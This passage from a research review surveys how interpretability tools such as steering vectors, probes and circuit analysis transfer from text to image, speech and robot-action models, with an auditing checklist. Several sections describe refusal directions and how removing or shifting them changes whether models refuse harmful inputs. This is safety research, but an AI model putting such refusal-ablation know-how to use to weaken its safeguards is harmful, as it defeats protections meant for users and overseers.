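The largest gain amounts to 11 more correct answers. Most of the benefit comes from steering the text tokens, which suggests that the vector mainly changes how the model processes the question. If so, its usefulness on image tasks doesn't show that image tokens represent "left" the way words do. In a smaller demonstration that tests image tokens more directly, Gan and colleagues added the text direction for "red" to the image tokens of a yellow-orange picture, and PaliGemma2-10B's answer shifted to orange and then to red.

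On five other datasets, the same kind of vector raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points. Without CLEVR, a set of pictures of simple shapes, the average is about 4.5. It's unclear how specific these gains are, because a vector for object attributes also improved answers about spatial relations. Random vectors of the same size would provide a baseline.

Some models generate both text and images, so researchers can test transfer in both directions. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, divided the effect of a vector from the other modality by that of a vector from the same one. In the middle layers of UniAR, this ratio averaged 0.84 for images and 0.74 for text. The average ratios across three models and several layer ranges varied widely by concept:

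| Concept | Text vector on images | Image vector on text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The last row is weak evidence against transfer, because left-right vectors mostly failed in their own modality too. Ratios above 1 can result from a poor image vector rather than an unusually good text vector.

Zeng and colleagues' measurements also match the formula for probes. In UniAR, the average representation of happy pictures was more than ten times closer to that of sad pictures than to that of happy sentences, so $\mu_m$ differed greatly between modalities. The direction from sad to happy, $u_m$, was partly shared, with a cosine of 0.47 between the two modalities.

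This offset matters for safety. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) took the direction that separates refused from accepted text requests and strengthened each image prompt's component along it. At most layers of three models, the models then refused unsafe images more often than safe ones. At one layer of Gemma3-4B, however, the model refused 96.4% of the safe images. The activations of safe and unsafe images both pointed towards refusal, like the scores of 5 and 1 in the example above.

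To correct this, D'Incà and colleagues subtracted the average activation for randomly coloured images from every activation. This shifts all images by the same amount along the text direction, so their ranking stays the same. The correction therefore helps only where the text direction already separates safe images from unsafe ones.

The offset also appears in other models. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) examined five models at three layers each. Adding any image, harmful or not, shifted the activations in a similar direction. This shift overlapped with the text-derived refusal direction in all 15 cases, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.35.

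Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, report that a refusal direction derived from text transfers almost completely to speech in Qwen2.5-Omni. They measured the model's tendency to refuse at its first output token. Removing the text-derived direction from spoken prompts had 0.99 of the effect of removing a speech-derived one, while transfer from speech to text reached 0.73. The recordings were synthetic readings of written prompts, so the model may have formed an internal transcript and then used its text mechanism. The result therefore provides little evidence about tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out.

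*SARSteer* (2025) found that safety vectors derived from speech failed and concluded that speech activations cannot support this kind of steering. Foo and Lee's speech-derived direction did work, so that conclusion is probably too general. The two studies measured different outcomes, though, and neither result shows that speech vectors work in most models.

Circuit diagrams are harder to transfer than directions. In Nikankin and colleagues' tasks, the text circuit's components for the question and answer also worked on images, but its components for processing the data did not. A diagram made on text could therefore describe the end of an image circuit correctly but get the beginning wrong.

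### Models trained to output robot actions

A vision-language-action model controls a robot. Developers usually take a model that already accepts images and text, add a module that outputs movements, and train it again, which may change its language mechanisms.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on ten tasks from LIBERO, a set of robot demonstrations. They changed the instructions and used patching to measure how each layer of the action module affected the predicted movement. Swapping direction words such as "left" and "right" had large effects in both models. In GR00T, naming an object that was not in the scene had almost the same estimated effect as using a synonym for the correct object.

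The study shows that language influences the actions, but it does not show that language mechanisms survived action training. Wulff and Cangelosi did not compare the models with their backbones as they were before that training. They also measured the action module, which the backbones do not have. Because they compared every prediction with the original demonstration, a robot that correctly followed a reversed instruction would appear to make an error.

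The result for absent objects even raises doubts about how much these models use nouns. But with so few tasks, the scene may reveal what to do. Wulff and Cangelosi cite Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), who found that fine-tuned models of this kind behaved almost identically without an instruction when they received visual activations from a normal run. Such a model's language circuits could be intact but have little influence on its movements.

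To test what survives action training, researchers could give the vision-language part the same text questions before and after that training, then compare its probes and repeat the knockouts of its important heads. They would also need a checkpoint from before fine-tuning on the ten tasks, since that step alone could teach a model to ignore instructions.

In the same study, gradient-based estimates of patching effects had a correlation of 0.95 with the exact effects in GR00T but only 0.09 in π0.5, so a fast method that works on one model can fail on another.

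### Whether each modality needs its own research

The best argument for studying each modality separately is that text-based methods cannot find what text does not express. A probe trained on transcripts will not learn to detect sarcasm from tone of voice, and a circuit diagram based on sentences has no component for combining the image patches that show a tree. Wulff and Cangelosi make a similar point about action modules, which have no counterpart in a language model. Zeng and colleagues are more optimistic about shared tools, and hope that safety interventions found in one modality will carry over to others.

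Sceptics can reply that interpretability methods have yet to prove useful even on text, so extending them to more modalities is premature. Gan and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that prompting controls text-only models better than steering does. If so, it is hard to justify years of work on steering vectors for images.

How well a method works on text does not determine how well it works on images or speech. On five additional image datasets, Gan and colleagues found that prompting raised accuracy by 1.0 point and steering raised it by 7.6 points. A study by He and colleagues used a probe trained on speech activations to choose which spoken questions to pass to a stronger model. On three sets of questions, accuracy was 80.8% with the probe and 77.3% when a small language model made the choice from transcripts. The probe also saved 0.64 seconds on questions that the speech model answered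 itself under both methods.

Both successes used simple tools, an average difference and a linear classifier, and neither required mapping a circuit. These results support testing simple methods on every modality now. Detailed circuit analysis is most justified where transfer fails, as in early layers and at image tokens, but even there it should have to outperform a simple baseline.

### What an auditor should repeat

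Someone auditing a multimodal model can start with text findings but should repeat these checks for each input type:

| Finding from text | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A probe detects a property | The choice of layer, token position and cutoff, including false alarms on harmless inputs |
| A vector changes behaviour | The strength, the side effects on harmless inputs, and a comparison with random vectors of the same size |
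| Certain heads matter | The knockouts, with random heads from the same layers as a control |
| A circuit explains a task | The part that processes the input in full, and spot checks of the rest |

*OMNIGUARD* (2025) trains its classifier for harmful inputs on the layer where matched pairs, such as an image and its caption, differ most from random pairs. The token position can matter as much as the layer. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026), probes on activations averaged over text positions had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.75, while probes on activations averaged over audio positions had an AUC of 0.32 to 0.57.

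That study also shows that a useless probe can look nearly perfect if the training and test data share recordings. The AUC was close to 1 when questions about the same recording appeared in both sets, but fell to about chance when all questions about a recording were kept in the same set. Tests on images need the same precaution if several questions share a picture.

An accurate probe does not show that the model uses what the probe detects. Foo and Lee could distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at an early layer, but removing the direction there had about one seventieth of the effect of removing it at a later layer. Interventions that produced similar changes in the first-token measure often altered the written answers in one model but never in another. Auditors therefore need to test interventions on each input type and examine complete answers as well as internal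 scores.
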